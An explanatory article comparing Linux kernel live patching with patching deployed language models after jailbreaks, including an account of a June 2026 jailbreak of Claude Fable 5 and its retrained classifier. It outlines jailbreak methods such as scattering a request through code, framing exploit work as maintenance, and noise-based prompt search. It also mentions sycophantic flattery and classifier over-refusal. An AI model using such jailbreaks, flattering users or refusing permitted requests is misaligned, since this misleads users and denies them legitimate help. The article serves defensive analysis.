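# Live patching of deployed language models after a jailbreak: what runtime software patching offers and whether a patch can be shown to break nothing else

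## Where a deployed model can be changed, and what it would mean to verify the change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer these models to the public as chatbots and coding assistants. They train the models, and build software around them, to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer would like to ship a patch, as software companies do for security holes. A patch is a narrow change to a deployed system that corrects a specific fault. Operating systems also support live patching, which replaces faulty code in a running program without restarting it. Whether anything comparable works for a language model depends on which part of the system the developer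 changes, and on what anyone can then show about the result.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a user discovers that it will answer if the question is scattered in pieces through a computer program and the chatbot has to reassemble it first. The developer wants to fix this tonight. The fix must not stop the chatbot from telling a pharmacist how much atropine, an antidote, to give a farm worker poisoned by a pesticide from the same chemical family.

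Before the pharmacist's question reaches the model, the software puts a system prompt in front of it, a block of instructions that the developer has written for every conversation. An input classifier then checks the request. This is a safety classifier, a smaller model that scores requests or answers for harmfulness and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses.

A request that scores below the threshold goes on to the main model, which turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. The results are activations, intermediate numbers that exist only while the model processes this input. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, usually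 with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the stack again until the answer is complete. An output classifier checks the answer as it is generated and can cut it off, so the pharmacist sees only the text that passes.

Real systems combine these stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers failed against the scattered-program trick, and against answers in a private code that looked harmless without the question. The replacement classifier evaluates the answer together with the request. Anthropic also added probes, simple formulas that turn a weighted sum of the main model's activations into a probability of harm. Probes add almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. In a trial on live traffic, the finished system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

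### Five places for a patch

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, sorts the defences by the stage at which they act. An earlier survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2025), has a separate class for methods that change the model's internal state while it runs. For patching, it helps to sort defences by what the developer has to alter: the text in front of the request, a classifier, the activations, the weights through direct calculation, or the weights through further training.

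Prompt text is the quickest thing to change. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the same night it became clear that an update had made the model flatter its users, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Deleting the new text removes the patch. A learned prefix is a short sequence of numbers, found by training, that the software attaches to every input where words would otherwise go. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained one for a small model in 1.7 hours. An operator can remove it by no longer attaching it.

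Changing a classifier takes longer if it needs new training. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had an improved classifier ready about three weeks after a reported jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A developer who has kept the old classifier can go back to it quickly, since the main model has not changed. Moving the classifier's threshold needs no training, but it shifts the verdict on every borderline request, whatever the subject.

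Activation steering shifts a model's behaviour by changing its activations at run time, without changing its weights. In the simplest version, the software adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer. Finding the right numbers takes work beforehand, but the software can then start or stop adding them from one request to the next.

A weight edit is a calculated change to a few of a model's weights, meant to alter one behaviour. The editing method MEMIT, for instance, directly computes new values for weights in chosen layers. Operators must then copy the altered weights to every machine that runs the model, and they can remove the edit by restoring the saved original values.

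Retraining is the slowest way to change a deployed model. Xu and colleagues credit it with the most durable protection because the model itself learns to resist jailbreaks, but each model must be retrained separately, which takes computing power, expertise and good data. Undoing the change can also be slow. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll GPT-4o back to its previous version because it wanted to keep the service stable.

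### Why a jailbreak is unlike an ordinary bug

SQL injection is an attack on websites in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix this by ensuring that the database never treats typed text as a command. A programmer can find the faulty line, replace it, and reason about every possible input at once.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no line of code that can be replaced to fix the flaw. He is writing about prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking in which an attacker hides instructions inside a document that the model processes. A database keeps instructions and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token in a single stream. Refusals work in much the same way, since no line of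 code in the model lists the forbidden questions. Instead, training has given the model a rough boundary between what it answers and what it refuses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that better training data can sharpen this boundary but never make it perfect.

In the space of all possible prompts, those that get the nerve-agent recipe out of the chatbot form a region, probably an irregular one in many separate pieces. The bug report contains only one of these prompts, and nobody knows where the region's boundary is.

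Xu and colleagues' definition shows how loosely bounded a jailbreak is. The attacker starts from a harmful request *P*_harm that the model would refuse, and applies a transformation *T* to get a prompt *P*_j = *T*(*P*_harm). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's response fulfils *P*_harm. The judge ignores *P*_j, because *T* can be any rewriting and may have made the request unrecognisable. A reported prompt can therefore vary in two ways. An attacker can keep the request and change the transformation, for example by putting the nerve-agent question as a riddle, or keep the transformation and change the request, for example by scattering a question about explosives through the same program. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests.

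In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev adapted the reasoning that Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that no finite set of axioms can settle all of mathematics. The proof implies that no patch can be final, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the prompts that work. Vassilev recommends continuing to look for weaknesses and update the guardrails until finding such a prompt takes more resources than attackers have.

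A small code change often fixes a flaw in ordinary software, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares the two fields, notes that some flaws in ordinary software cannot be fixed.

### What "the patch works" can mean

Someone who says a patch works may be making any of three claims. In what follows, *f* is the system before the patch, *f*′ is the system after it, *x*₀ is the reported prompt, and *V* is the set of variants of *x*₀.

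1. The patch stops the reported prompt: *f*′ gives no recipe in reply to *x*₀.
2. The patch stops variants: *f*′ gives no harmful answer to any prompt in *V*.
3. The patch leaves other behaviour alone: for prompts outside *V*, *f*′ behaves as *f* did.

The first claim is easy to check but of little use without the second. The third is the one that matters to the pharmacist. A side effect is any change in behaviour that the patch was not meant to cause, and a regression is a side effect that worsens something that worked before.

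Researchers who edit facts in language models (for example, replacing one prime minister's name with the next) arrived at nearly the same division years ago. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) calls an edit reliable if the model gives the new answer to the edited question, general if it also gives that answer to equivalent questions, and local if its output on unrelated questions hardly changes. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) calls the set of inputs that an edit ought to affect the "editing scope". The same three measures are still standard in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026).

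The borrowed measures fit jailbreaks imperfectly. Variants of a factual question are paraphrases, and no one is hunting for the odd phrasing that brings the old prime minister back. With a jailbreak someone is. The usual measures of locality are also averages. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* takes the difference between the old and new models' output probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly) and averages it over a sample of unrelated prompts:

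E[ KL( *f*(·|*x*) ‖ *f*′(·|*x*) ) ], with *x* drawn from the unrelated prompts.

If the patch ruins the answer to one prompt in ten thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, this average barely changes, even if the ruined answer is the one about atropine.

The choice of scoring rule can change how editing methods rank. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) tested four methods on the same model and the same facts. MEMIT came first, with a score of 0.866, when an edit counted as a success if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It fell to last place, with 0.312, when each word of the new answer had to be more probable than every alternative.

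The second and third claims are also in tension. A developer who doesn't know exactly where *V* ends and wants to cover all of it has to block some prompts just outside it, such as the pharmacist's. If the chatbot refuses his harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, that is over-refusal, usually called a false positive when a classifier does the blocking. This happened on a large scale when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that deliberately caught almost all biology questions, including everyday health questions, and sent them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it took several weeks and cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic then had to check again that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests.

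### Proof, statistical bound, chosen tests

Each of the three claims can rest on evidence of very different strength.

A proof covers every input in a stated set and nothing outside it. For the chatbot, it might show that the patched system will refuse every prompt made by replacing up to three words of the reported prompt with synonyms from a given list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, and judges that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

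A statistical bound covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The developer draws prompts at random from it, counts the failures, and might conclude with 95% confidence that the patched chatbot wrongly refuses fewer than one in a thousand questions of the kind that pharmacists sent it last month. In symbols, the probability of failure for *x* drawn from *D* is at most *ε*, with confidence 1 − *δ*. The statement has a definite meaning only if *D*, *ε* and *δ* are specified. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible than absolute ones for complex systems, but warns that they may miss rare events.

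Jailbreaks pose a further problem because attackers do not draw prompts at random. CNAS describes a technique from the UK's AI Security Institute that adds random noise to refused prompts until some get through, treats the share that get through as a score, and keeps adjusting the attack to raise it. This process may find in an afternoon a prompt that would turn up once in a billion random draws. A statistical bound therefore suits the claim about side effects much better than the claim about variants, because side effects fall on ordinary users, whose questions the developer can sample.

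The weakest evidence is a pass on chosen tests. If the patched system handles a list of prompts correctly, that strictly shows only how it behaves on those prompts. A good list is still useful, but OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users generally looked good before launch, and none of the tests that decided the launch measured flattery.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) grades such evidence from 0 to 9. Improvised tests are level 1 and standardised tests are level 2. Level 9 requires a bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold. Proof that the probability is zero is a special case. A bound from random sampling does not reach level 9, because an unlucky sample can make it false.

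Strong evidence is sometimes easy to get, so it is worth checking which claim it supports. Suppose the developer adds only a filter that refuses the reported prompt, matched character for character. This proves the first claim. It also proves the third, because the system handles every other prompt, including the pharmacist's, exactly as before. But an attacker can get past the filter by adding a comma. To block such variants, the developer must make the filter refuse similar prompts too, and then nobody can tell by inspection which other prompts it will refuse.

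## Linux kernel live patching: how running code is replaced and put back

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Every program on the machine depends on it, so installing a new kernel normally requires restarting the machine. Bhat (2018), in *Rebootless Kernel Updates*, notes that a restart causes downtime, drops open network connections, and loses the results of long-running computations. Administrators who delay the restart to avoid this disruption leave known security holes open until they restart.

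With live patching, administrators don't have to choose between rebooting to install a fix and leaving the kernel vulnerable. Ksplice, an early live patching system for Linux, began at MIT and now belongs to Oracle. SUSE and Red Hat, which sell versions of Linux, built kGraft and kpatch respectively. The standard kernel now includes livepatch, which combines ideas from the two.

### From a source patch to a redirected function

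Suppose a kernel function copies a name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length. An attacker can supply a longer name and overwrite the memory next to the buffer. The fix adds one line at the top of the function to return an error if the name is longer than 64 bytes.

A programmer makes this change in the source code, but the machine runs compiled code, so a tool has to work out which compiled functions the change affects. In current kernels that tool is a script called klp-build. *livepatch/klp-build* (Poimboeuf, 2025) describes how the script builds the original kernel and computes a checksum for each function. The script then applies the source patch, rebuilds the kernel with the same options, and detects which functions changed. Finally, it packs the new versions into a kernel module, a file of code that Linux can load while it runs. Comparing compiled code is safer than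 relying on the source text because compilers often copy a short function into the functions that call it, so one edited line can change several compiled functions.

Molnar (2025), in *objtool changes for v6.19*, submitted klp-build to the kernel in December 2025 as a complete rewrite of kpatch's build tool, which developers had maintained outside the kernel since 2012. The rewrite is about 3,000 lines shorter. It also fixes a problem with kernel code that records its own line number, where adding a line near the top of a file made unchanged functions further down look changed. The kpatch project has since moved to maintenance mode and will support only older kernels. In March 2026 Poimboeuf (2026), in *objtool/arm64*, posted 14 patches to make klp-build work on 64-bit Arm processors. Bug fixes for the tool were still going into the kernel in August.

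According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* guide, the finished module contains the new functions and a table that matches each one to the name of the function it replaces. When an administrator loads the module, the kernel looks up each old function's address in memory. If it cannot find one, it rejects the whole patch, unless the missing function belongs to another module that is not loaded yet.

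Livepatch redirects calls using ftrace, a kernel facility for tracing function calls. When the kernel is compiled for tracing, the compiler leaves a spot at the start of each traceable function where ftrace can insert a call to other code, called a handler. Livepatch registers a handler that redirects execution to the new function. This has to happen before the old function changes its arguments or the stack, the memory where a task keeps temporary values and return addresses, so that the new function receives the same arguments and returns to the same caller. The old code stays in memory, unused.

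Some functions are out of reach. Livepatch cannot redirect the functions that make up ftrace, for example, because the redirection would call itself forever.

### When each task may switch

Redirection affects only new calls, so some task (a running program or one thread of it) may be halfway through the old function when the patch is applied. This is harmless for the name-length repair. According to the documentation, many fixes likewise only add a check and don't change how the function interacts with the rest of the kernel, so each function can switch to its new version independently.

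Functions that depend on each other are harder to replace. For example, two functions might together move an item from one list to another. Each list has a lock that a task must take before changing the list, and any other task that needs the lock has to wait. In the old code, `begin_move` takes lock A and calls `finish_move`, which takes lock B and moves the item. Other kernel code takes B before A, so two tasks can end up waiting for each other forever, which is called a deadlock. The patch fixes this by reversing the order, so that the new `begin_move` takes B and the new `finish_move` takes A.

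Suppose a task is inside the old `begin_move`, holding lock A, when the redirection takes effect. The task then calls `finish_move` and runs the new version, which tries to take A again.

| `begin_move` | `finish_move` | Order of locks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | A, then B | works, with the original risk of deadlock |
| new | new | B, then A | works |
| old | new | A, then A | the task waits forever for a lock it already holds |
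| new | old | B, then B | the same |

The old and new versions of the program both work correctly on this path, so the failure comes entirely from mixing old and new functions.

A consistency model is the rule that decides when each running task may switch from old code to new, so as to prevent mixtures of the two. Livepatch flags each task as old or new. While a patch is in transition, the handler sends tasks flagged as new to the new functions and lets the others keep using the old ones. A newly created task inherits its parent's flag.

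The kernel changes a task's flag only at certain moments. For a sleeping task, it reads the stack, which records every function that the task has entered and not yet left. If the stack contains neither `begin_move` nor `finish_move`, the task can switch. Otherwise the kernel tries again later. In most cases, livepatch can switch most or all tasks this way on the first try. According to Oracle, Ksplice makes a similar check, comparing the addresses on the stacks of all running tasks with a list of the functions awaiting replacement.

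The check is reliable only if the kernel reads the stack correctly. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, says live patching came late to 64-bit Arm machines partly because there was no accepted method for reading stacks reliably.

A task can also switch when it finishes a system call (a program's request to the kernel) and returns to the program's own code, because it is then not in the middle of any kernel function. A program that computes for a long time without making system calls switches the next time the hardware interrupts it. If a task is asleep inside an affected function, the kernel sends it a fake signal every 15 seconds, which wakes the task and makes it leave the kernel without delivering anything to the program.

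The transition usually takes a few seconds, but a single task that fails to switch over can delay it indefinitely. Only one patch can be in transition at a time.

Ksplice and the original kpatch stopped every processor, checked every stack, and switched the whole system at once. Bhat gives the delay for Ksplice as 0.7 milliseconds. This method does not work for functions that are always on some task's stack. Bhat's example is `schedule()`, the function that hands the processor from one task to another, which kpatch could not replace.

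Switching everything at once avoids a deadlock that can occur in the lock example when tasks switch separately. Livepatch keeps a task that is inside the old `begin_move` on old code until it returns, because that function is on the task's stack. But a second task may already have switched to the new code. The first task can then hold A and wait for B while the second holds B and waits for A. They deadlock even though each has run matching versions, and since neither can leave the affected functions, the transition never finishes.

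The documentation gives changed lock order as a case where the whole affected unit, which may be one thread or the entire kernel, has to switch to the new code at the same time. But livepatch switches tasks one at a time. Bhat lists changes in locking rules among the open challenges for livepatch and similar systems. Whoever writes such a patch has to notice the problem, because livepatch does not detect it.

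Livepatch's guarantee is therefore fairly narrow. Unless someone forces the transition, no task switches to the new code while it is in the middle of a changed function. Livepatch does not check that the new function is correct. If the programmer types 46 where the length check should have 64, every task will still move to the wrong check. The fault in the CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024 was also in the update's content rather than its delivery.

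### Going back

An administrator can cancel a patch during the transition by writing the opposite value to a control file. Tasks that have already switched then return to the old code under the same rules. Disabling a patch after the transition works the same way, through a new transition back to the old code. When that transition ends, the kernel stops redirecting the functions and the administrator can remove the module from memory.

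Removing the module is safe only if no task is running or sleeping in its code. If a task were sleeping inside the new `finish_move` when the administrator deleted the module, it would wake and resume at an address where the function no longer exists. A completed transition rules this out, because every task has passed one of the safe moments.

Administrators can also force a stuck transition, which marks every task as switched, whether or not it has passed a safe moment. A task still asleep in the old code then counts as patched. If the administrator was disabling the patch, a task still asleep in the module's code counts as having left it. Because the flags no longer show which code each task is in, the kernel permanently disables removal of patch modules. The documentation advises administrators to get clearance from the patch's distributor before using force, and afterwards to plan a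 restart and apply no more live patches.

If two live patches to the same kernel change the same function, the second has to build on the first, so the order of installation matters. The Linux kernel documentation's *Atomic Replace & Cumulative Patches* recommends cumulative patches, each of which contains every change still wanted from earlier patches and replaces those patches in a single transition. A developer can withdraw one faulty repair by leaving it out of the next cumulative patch and keeping the others.

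Going back from a cumulative patch is harder because the kernel has no direct way to restore the patches that the cumulative one replaced. An administrator can load an older cumulative patch again, but this is safe only if the patches do nothing except replace functions. Some patches also run extra code to adjust data when they start or stop. During a replacement, the kernel runs only the incoming patch's extra code, and an older patch cannot contain instructions for undoing something that a newer one introduced.

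### Data that the old code left behind

Replacing functions leaves the data in memory unchanged, but some repairs need that data to change too. Arnold and Kaashoek (2009) measured how often this happens by testing their system, Ksplice, on all 64 significant security patches for Linux on 32-bit Intel-type processors from May 2005 to May 2008. Ksplice could turn 56 of them into live updates without anyone writing new code. It could apply the other eight after a programmer added an average of about 17 lines to each.

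Corbet (2008), in *Ksplice and kreplace*, explains what the added lines were for. One vulnerability arose because some drivers failed to set a protective flag on the records that describe regions of memory. Corrected drivers would set the flag on every new record, but the records already in memory would still lack it, so a system that had been running for months would stay vulnerable. The live update therefore needed an extra function to set the flag on the existing records.

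A repair that adds a field to a record is harder. Records already in memory have no room for it, and moving them to larger spaces would mean finding and correcting every pointer to them. Ksplice, and later livepatch, store the new field separately and leave the record unchanged. The Linux kernel documentation's *Shadow Variables* explains that livepatch finds the field through a table, using the original record's address and an identifying number.

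The documentation uses a real bug in the Wi-Fi code as an example. The bug could occur when an access point was sending to a device in power-saving mode just as the device woke up. The fix added a lock to the record that the kernel keeps for each connected device. A live patch can create this lock as a shadow variable whenever the kernel creates a new device record, but devices that connected before the patch then have no lock. In the sample code, the patched function runs without the lock for those devices, so the bug remains for them until they reconnect. Alternatively, the patch can create the missing lock the first time the patched function needs it, which covers existing devices too.

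Corbet thought the procedure was tiresome and had a significant chance of introducing new bugs, because the programmer must change every place that creates, uses or deletes the record. He added that patches rarely need this procedure.

Disabling a live patch restores the old functions but does not automatically undo changes to data. Flags that the patch set on existing records and its shadow variables remain unless the patch's author has written code to restore or delete them.

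### Can anyone prove that a moment is safe?

Stack checks are a practical rule. An exact test of when switching is safe would be better, but *A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) proved that no such test can work for every patch. The paper defines an update as valid if the running program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself, and shows that validity is undecidable.

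To see why this is undecidable, suppose the old version of a server runs an arbitrary program Q before entering its main loop, while the new version enters the main loop directly. If the server is updated while Q is running, the code already in progress finishes in its old version, so the server reaches a state of the new program if and only if Q finishes. A method that could always determine whether such updates work could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do.

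The result rules out a test that is right about every program and every patch, but a developer needs an answer only for one patch to one program. Gupta and colleagues went on to give sufficient conditions for a change to be valid, though some valid changes don't meet them.

In *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, Hayden, Smith and colleagues examined how well three simple timing rules work in practice. They used successive releases of OpenSSH (for remote logins), vsftpd (for file transfers) and ngIRCd (for chat). They took tests that should pass on both the old and the new release, and examined what would happen if the update arrived at each possible moment during each test. This gave 14.2 million combinations of test and update time. Many were provably redundant, because if a patch does not change a function, updating just before a call to it is the same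 as updating just after. Even with the redundant combinations removed, the OpenSSH tests took about 600 hours of processor time.

| Rule for when to update | Failed tests | Share of the harmless moments that the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Any time | 1.87 million (13%) | all |
| Only if the remaining old code uses nothing whose type has changed | about 49,000 (0.34%) | 68% |
| Only if no changed function is on the stack | about 495 (0.003%) | 59% |
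| Only at the start of a main loop | none | 0.14% |

The stack rule eliminates nearly all the failures, and an example in the paper shows how the rest can still happen. The old version of a web server counts each request in a function called `parse`, then calls `get_file`, which writes the count to a log. The new version moves the counting into `get_file`. If the update arrives after `parse` has finished and before `get_file` begins, neither function is on the stack, so the rule allows the update and the server counts the same request twice.

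The same error can occur when livepatch switches a sleeping task partway through a system call. A task that switches as it leaves the kernel has already run the whole call in old code, much like a server that updates only at the start of its main loop. Updating only at that point allowed just 0.14% of the harmless moments, but servers return to their main loops so often that the wait was usually under a millisecond. All three programs tested were single-threaded, so the tests could not have revealed the deadlock between two tasks.

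Testing an update at every possible moment still covers only the inputs that somebody chose. In *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012) sought proofs instead, and began by objecting to Gupta's definition of validity. One release of the FTP server vsftpd introduced a limit on connections from a single computer. If a computer already has more connections than the limit allows and keeps them open, the updated server never reaches a state the new program could be in, so the definition rejects a sensible update. Yet it accepts an update that disconnects every user, an interruption that live patching is meant to avoid.

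They instead have the programmer write down what a user of the server should be able to rely on. For a database, one such specification requires that after a user stores a value under a key, looking up the key returns that value, even if the server is updated and other operations that don't change the key run in between. The specification does not fix the key, the value or the other operations, so a proof covers every choice of them.

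To check it, they merge the old and new versions into one program. At each point where an update could happen, the merged program arbitrarily either updates or carries on without updating. They proved that the merged program satisfies a specification exactly when the original program satisfies it regardless of which of those points the update is applied at. Ordinary verification tools with no support for live updates can therefore check the merged program.

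They used two such tools, Thor and Otter. Thor can give a full proof, and did so for several updates to small programs they had written for the purpose. It also found a mistake they had made by accident in code for converting old data. Redis, a real database of about 12,000 lines, was too large for Thor, so they checked six Redis updates with Otter, which explores a program's possible paths without guaranteeing to cover them all. To keep the work manageable, they limited the "other operations" to one from a short list. Otter usually finished in about a minute or less, and checking an update took about four times as long as checking one version.

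The 2012 proofs covered stated properties of small, single-threaded programs. An operating system kernel is far larger and runs many tasks at once. Bhat's 2018 list of challenges for Linux live patching includes undecidability, meaning that nobody can prove, in the general case, that a patch and its transition lead to a valid state.

### What a reviewer can check by reading

Kernel developers ship live patches anyway, and they trust them largely because people have read the code. The name-length repair shows why this can work. The new function adds one comparison, then returns an error if the name is longer than 64 bytes and otherwise does exactly what the old function did. A reviewer can therefore tell which inputs the patch affects, and how, without running the code.

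Next, the reviewer searches the source code to list the places that call the function, and checks that each one handles the error. If a caller ignores the error and uses the space as though it contained a name, the patch has caused a regression, and the reviewer has found it by reading a few lines. Nobody can list the "callers" of a weight in a language model this way.

Some calls are harder to find because kernel code often stores a function's address and uses it to call the function later, so the function's name never appears at the call. The reviewer then has to find every place that stores the address. For the lock-order patch, a complete list of callers is not enough, because any code that takes either lock could cause a problem, even if it never calls the two functions. If a patch changes the meaning of a record, the reviewer has to check all the code that uses the record.

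The amount of code to read therefore depends on how far a change's effects can spread, and the number of edited lines is a poor guide to that. Arnold and Kaashoek found that 56 of their 64 security patches needed no extra code to handle existing data, which is encouraging.

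## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a reported jailbreak and a new classifier

Anthropic's June 2026 patch for Claude Fable 5 was a retrained classifier. Like the model itself, a classifier is a set of learned weights, so nobody could have reviewed the patch the way a kernel developer reviews a length check. Outsiders had to judge it by what Anthropic reported about its behaviour, at a time when the company and the US government disagreed about whether there was a serious fault.

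On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to the public. Anthropic added the extra safeguards because the model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

At launch, Anthropic put classifiers around Fable 5 to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When a classifier fires, the software passes the request to Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a weaker model, while an ordinary filter would give none. It also limits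 a blocked attacker to what Opus 4.8 will provide.

Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break these safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step work within days. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

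### Withdrawn after three days

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days. The model refused when they asked it directly to review code for security problems. By presenting the job as ordinary maintenance and working on the output by hand, they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says the report reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

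Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. The ban covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

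An administrator who distrusts a live patch can return to the old function, but Fable 5 was three days old and had no earlier version to return to. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to produce the replacement classifier, so a 90-minute deadline left it little choice but to withdraw the model or make its existing filters much stricter for everyone.

### Was there anything to fix?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, gave the government's side on X. According to Fortune (2026), he said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the control after he refused. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* includes Sacks's allegation that Amodei had said the jailbreak was not a serious risk. A source familiar with the government's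 thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and that officials would not have acted if the company had "moved to fix or pause access".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if every such finding led to a recall. Anthropic later ran the Amazon tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

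Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the bugs in the report but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers had used code with publicly known or deliberately planted flaws, so it is not very surprising that weaker models found them too. The comparison does not show whether the same technique could have uncovered a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Officials seem to have had a similar concern. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set.

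Katie Moussouris, who founded Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her firm, Luta Security, she went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. She argued that their prompts worked because they were defensive requests, the kind programmers make whenever they find a bug, fix it and test the fix, and that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at defence. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is weak support for her reading of the Amazon report because, by her account, her colleagues had not yet read the report and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had.

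If Moussouris is right, a better-drawn boundary would not solve the problem. The pharmacist asking about atropine sends a different message from someone who wants a nerve agent, so a good enough classifier could tell them apart. But a programmer fixing a bug and an attacker hunting for one may send the same words and the same file, and then no classifier that sees only the conversation can block one and allow the other. Anthropic makes a similar point about riskier work such as exploit development, where it says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

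### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic blocked the behaviour anyway. It worked with the government to train an improved classifier aimed at what the Amazon researchers had done, and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes how its cybersecurity filter works. A probe reads the main model's activations on all traffic and flags any exchange related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system combines its output with the probe's to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained this classifier on harmful exchanges that it had altered to resemble likely jailbreaks, then added attacks from automated attackers.

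Anthropic also has to decide which software security requests to allow. It divides them into four groups, ranging from harmless to criminal. Debugging and repairing known bugs are benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, meaning that the work helps both defenders and attackers. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and breaking into systems to test them. The prohibited group includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water supplies.

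The classifiers are meant to stop the last two groups. Because classifiers make mistakes near their cut-off, Anthropic sets the cut-off further towards the harmless end, where it also catches many low-risk requests and some benign ones. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

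The margin can also limit what some jailbreaks achieve. A trick that makes a request look slightly more innocent may get it past the cut-off, but the attacker gains little if the request came from inside the margin. More serious jailbreaks get past the margin and unlock one harmful behaviour, or many if they are universal. On 30 June Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then in the mildest group.

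According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique had only gotten the model to do routine defensive work. The new classifier therefore closed a gap in the safety margin, and when it works as designed on that technique, it blocks requests that the company considers unlikely to do harm.

### What the published figures cover

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also said that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

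Its posts don't give the number of test prompts behind the 99% figure for the reported technique, or explain how much those prompts differed from one another. The figure could describe 199 blocked attempts out of 200 or a far larger test, which would justify more confidence. The posts also don't give a separate percentage for variants of the technique, or mention anyone trying to adapt it to the new classifier, as a real attacker would.

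Anthropic published no figures for the new classifier's side effects, neither the false-positive rate nor the size of its increase. A programmer debugging a payment system on 1 July could not tell whether one request in fifty or one in five thousand would now go to the weaker model.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic, whose product was being tested, says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is about resistance to attack. Anthropic cites no CAISI figures and mentions no CAISI check on harmless requests. If the judgement also covers the old safeguards, as Anthropic's wording suggests, it is hard to reconcile with the same department's decision to restrict the model.

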